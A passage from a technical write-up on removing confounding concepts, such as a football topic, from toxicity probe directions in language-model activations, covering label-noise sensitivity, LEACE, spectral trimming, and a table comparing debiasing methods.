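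The joint regression needs very accurate labels to keep its apparent advantage. If a random 10% of the football labels are wrong, the coefficient on toxicity becomes $a + 0.49g$, which is 78 degrees from $a$. Even with 1% wrong, the angle is 39 degrees. Balancing the groups with the same labels gives the same result. A strong confounder shifts the activations so far that even a small uncorrected part of that shift can be larger than the concept's effect.

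LEACE is much less sensitive to this kind of error. Random mistakes shorten the vector $c$ but don't change its direction, and its length cancels out of the formula, so with enough texts the edit is the same as it would be without them. This doesn't hold for systematic mistakes, for instance if a language model labels the topics and tends to label abusive comments as football.

### When nobody has named the confounder

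Spectral adjustment seems most useful as a supplement to labels. It can reduce the effect of confounders that nobody has thought of, if they are strong and widely spread, and in simulations it did little harm when there was no confounding. Whitening also improved results on image benchmarks without labels for the spurious attribute.

Trimming after the regression can also correct for imperfect labels. With 10% of the football labels wrong, the joint regression leaves some of football's variation unexplained, all of it along $g$. Removing the top component of the remaining variation would therefore reduce the angle from 78 degrees to zero, given enough data. For a sparse probe, the researcher would regress the labelled attributes out of every column and out of the target label, then trim the residuals before running the lasso. The researcher should still check that the top component of the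 residuals isn't the concept.

The main reason not to rely on spectral adjustment alone is that researchers can't confirm from the singular values that it worked, as the strong-concept case showed. The adjustment may also miss a confounder that is weak or confined to a few latents, leaving researchers with the false belief that they have removed it.

Checking for any of this takes only a few labels. A few dozen harmless comments about football and toxic comments on other topics would show whether the probe still responds to football, even if they were too few to train on. Someone who suspects a particular confounder would therefore do better to label a small sample than to try several spectral adjustments and hope that one removes it.

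| Method | Confounder known and labelled | Suspected but unlabelled | Unknown | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | Yes | After labelling a sample | No | Removes part of a correlated concept |
| SPLINCE | Yes | After labelling a sample | No | Leaves the difference in means confounded |
| Balancing or reweighting | Yes | After labelling a sample | No | Needs accurate labels and texts where the attributes disagree |
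| Edited or paired texts | Yes | Yes, if the edit can isolate it | Pairs cancel what both texts share | Edits may change other things |
| Cluster-Norm | Rarely needed | If it forms clear clusters | If it forms clear clusters | Needs contrast pairs |
| CARE | Yes, as the context | If the contexts differ in it | Only if it varies with the contexts | One direction may not fit every context |
| Encoding probe | Yes | After labelling a sample | No | Sensitive to label errors and missing attributes |
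| Trim transform | As a supplement | As a supplement | If strong and widely spread | Can't tell a concept from a confounder |
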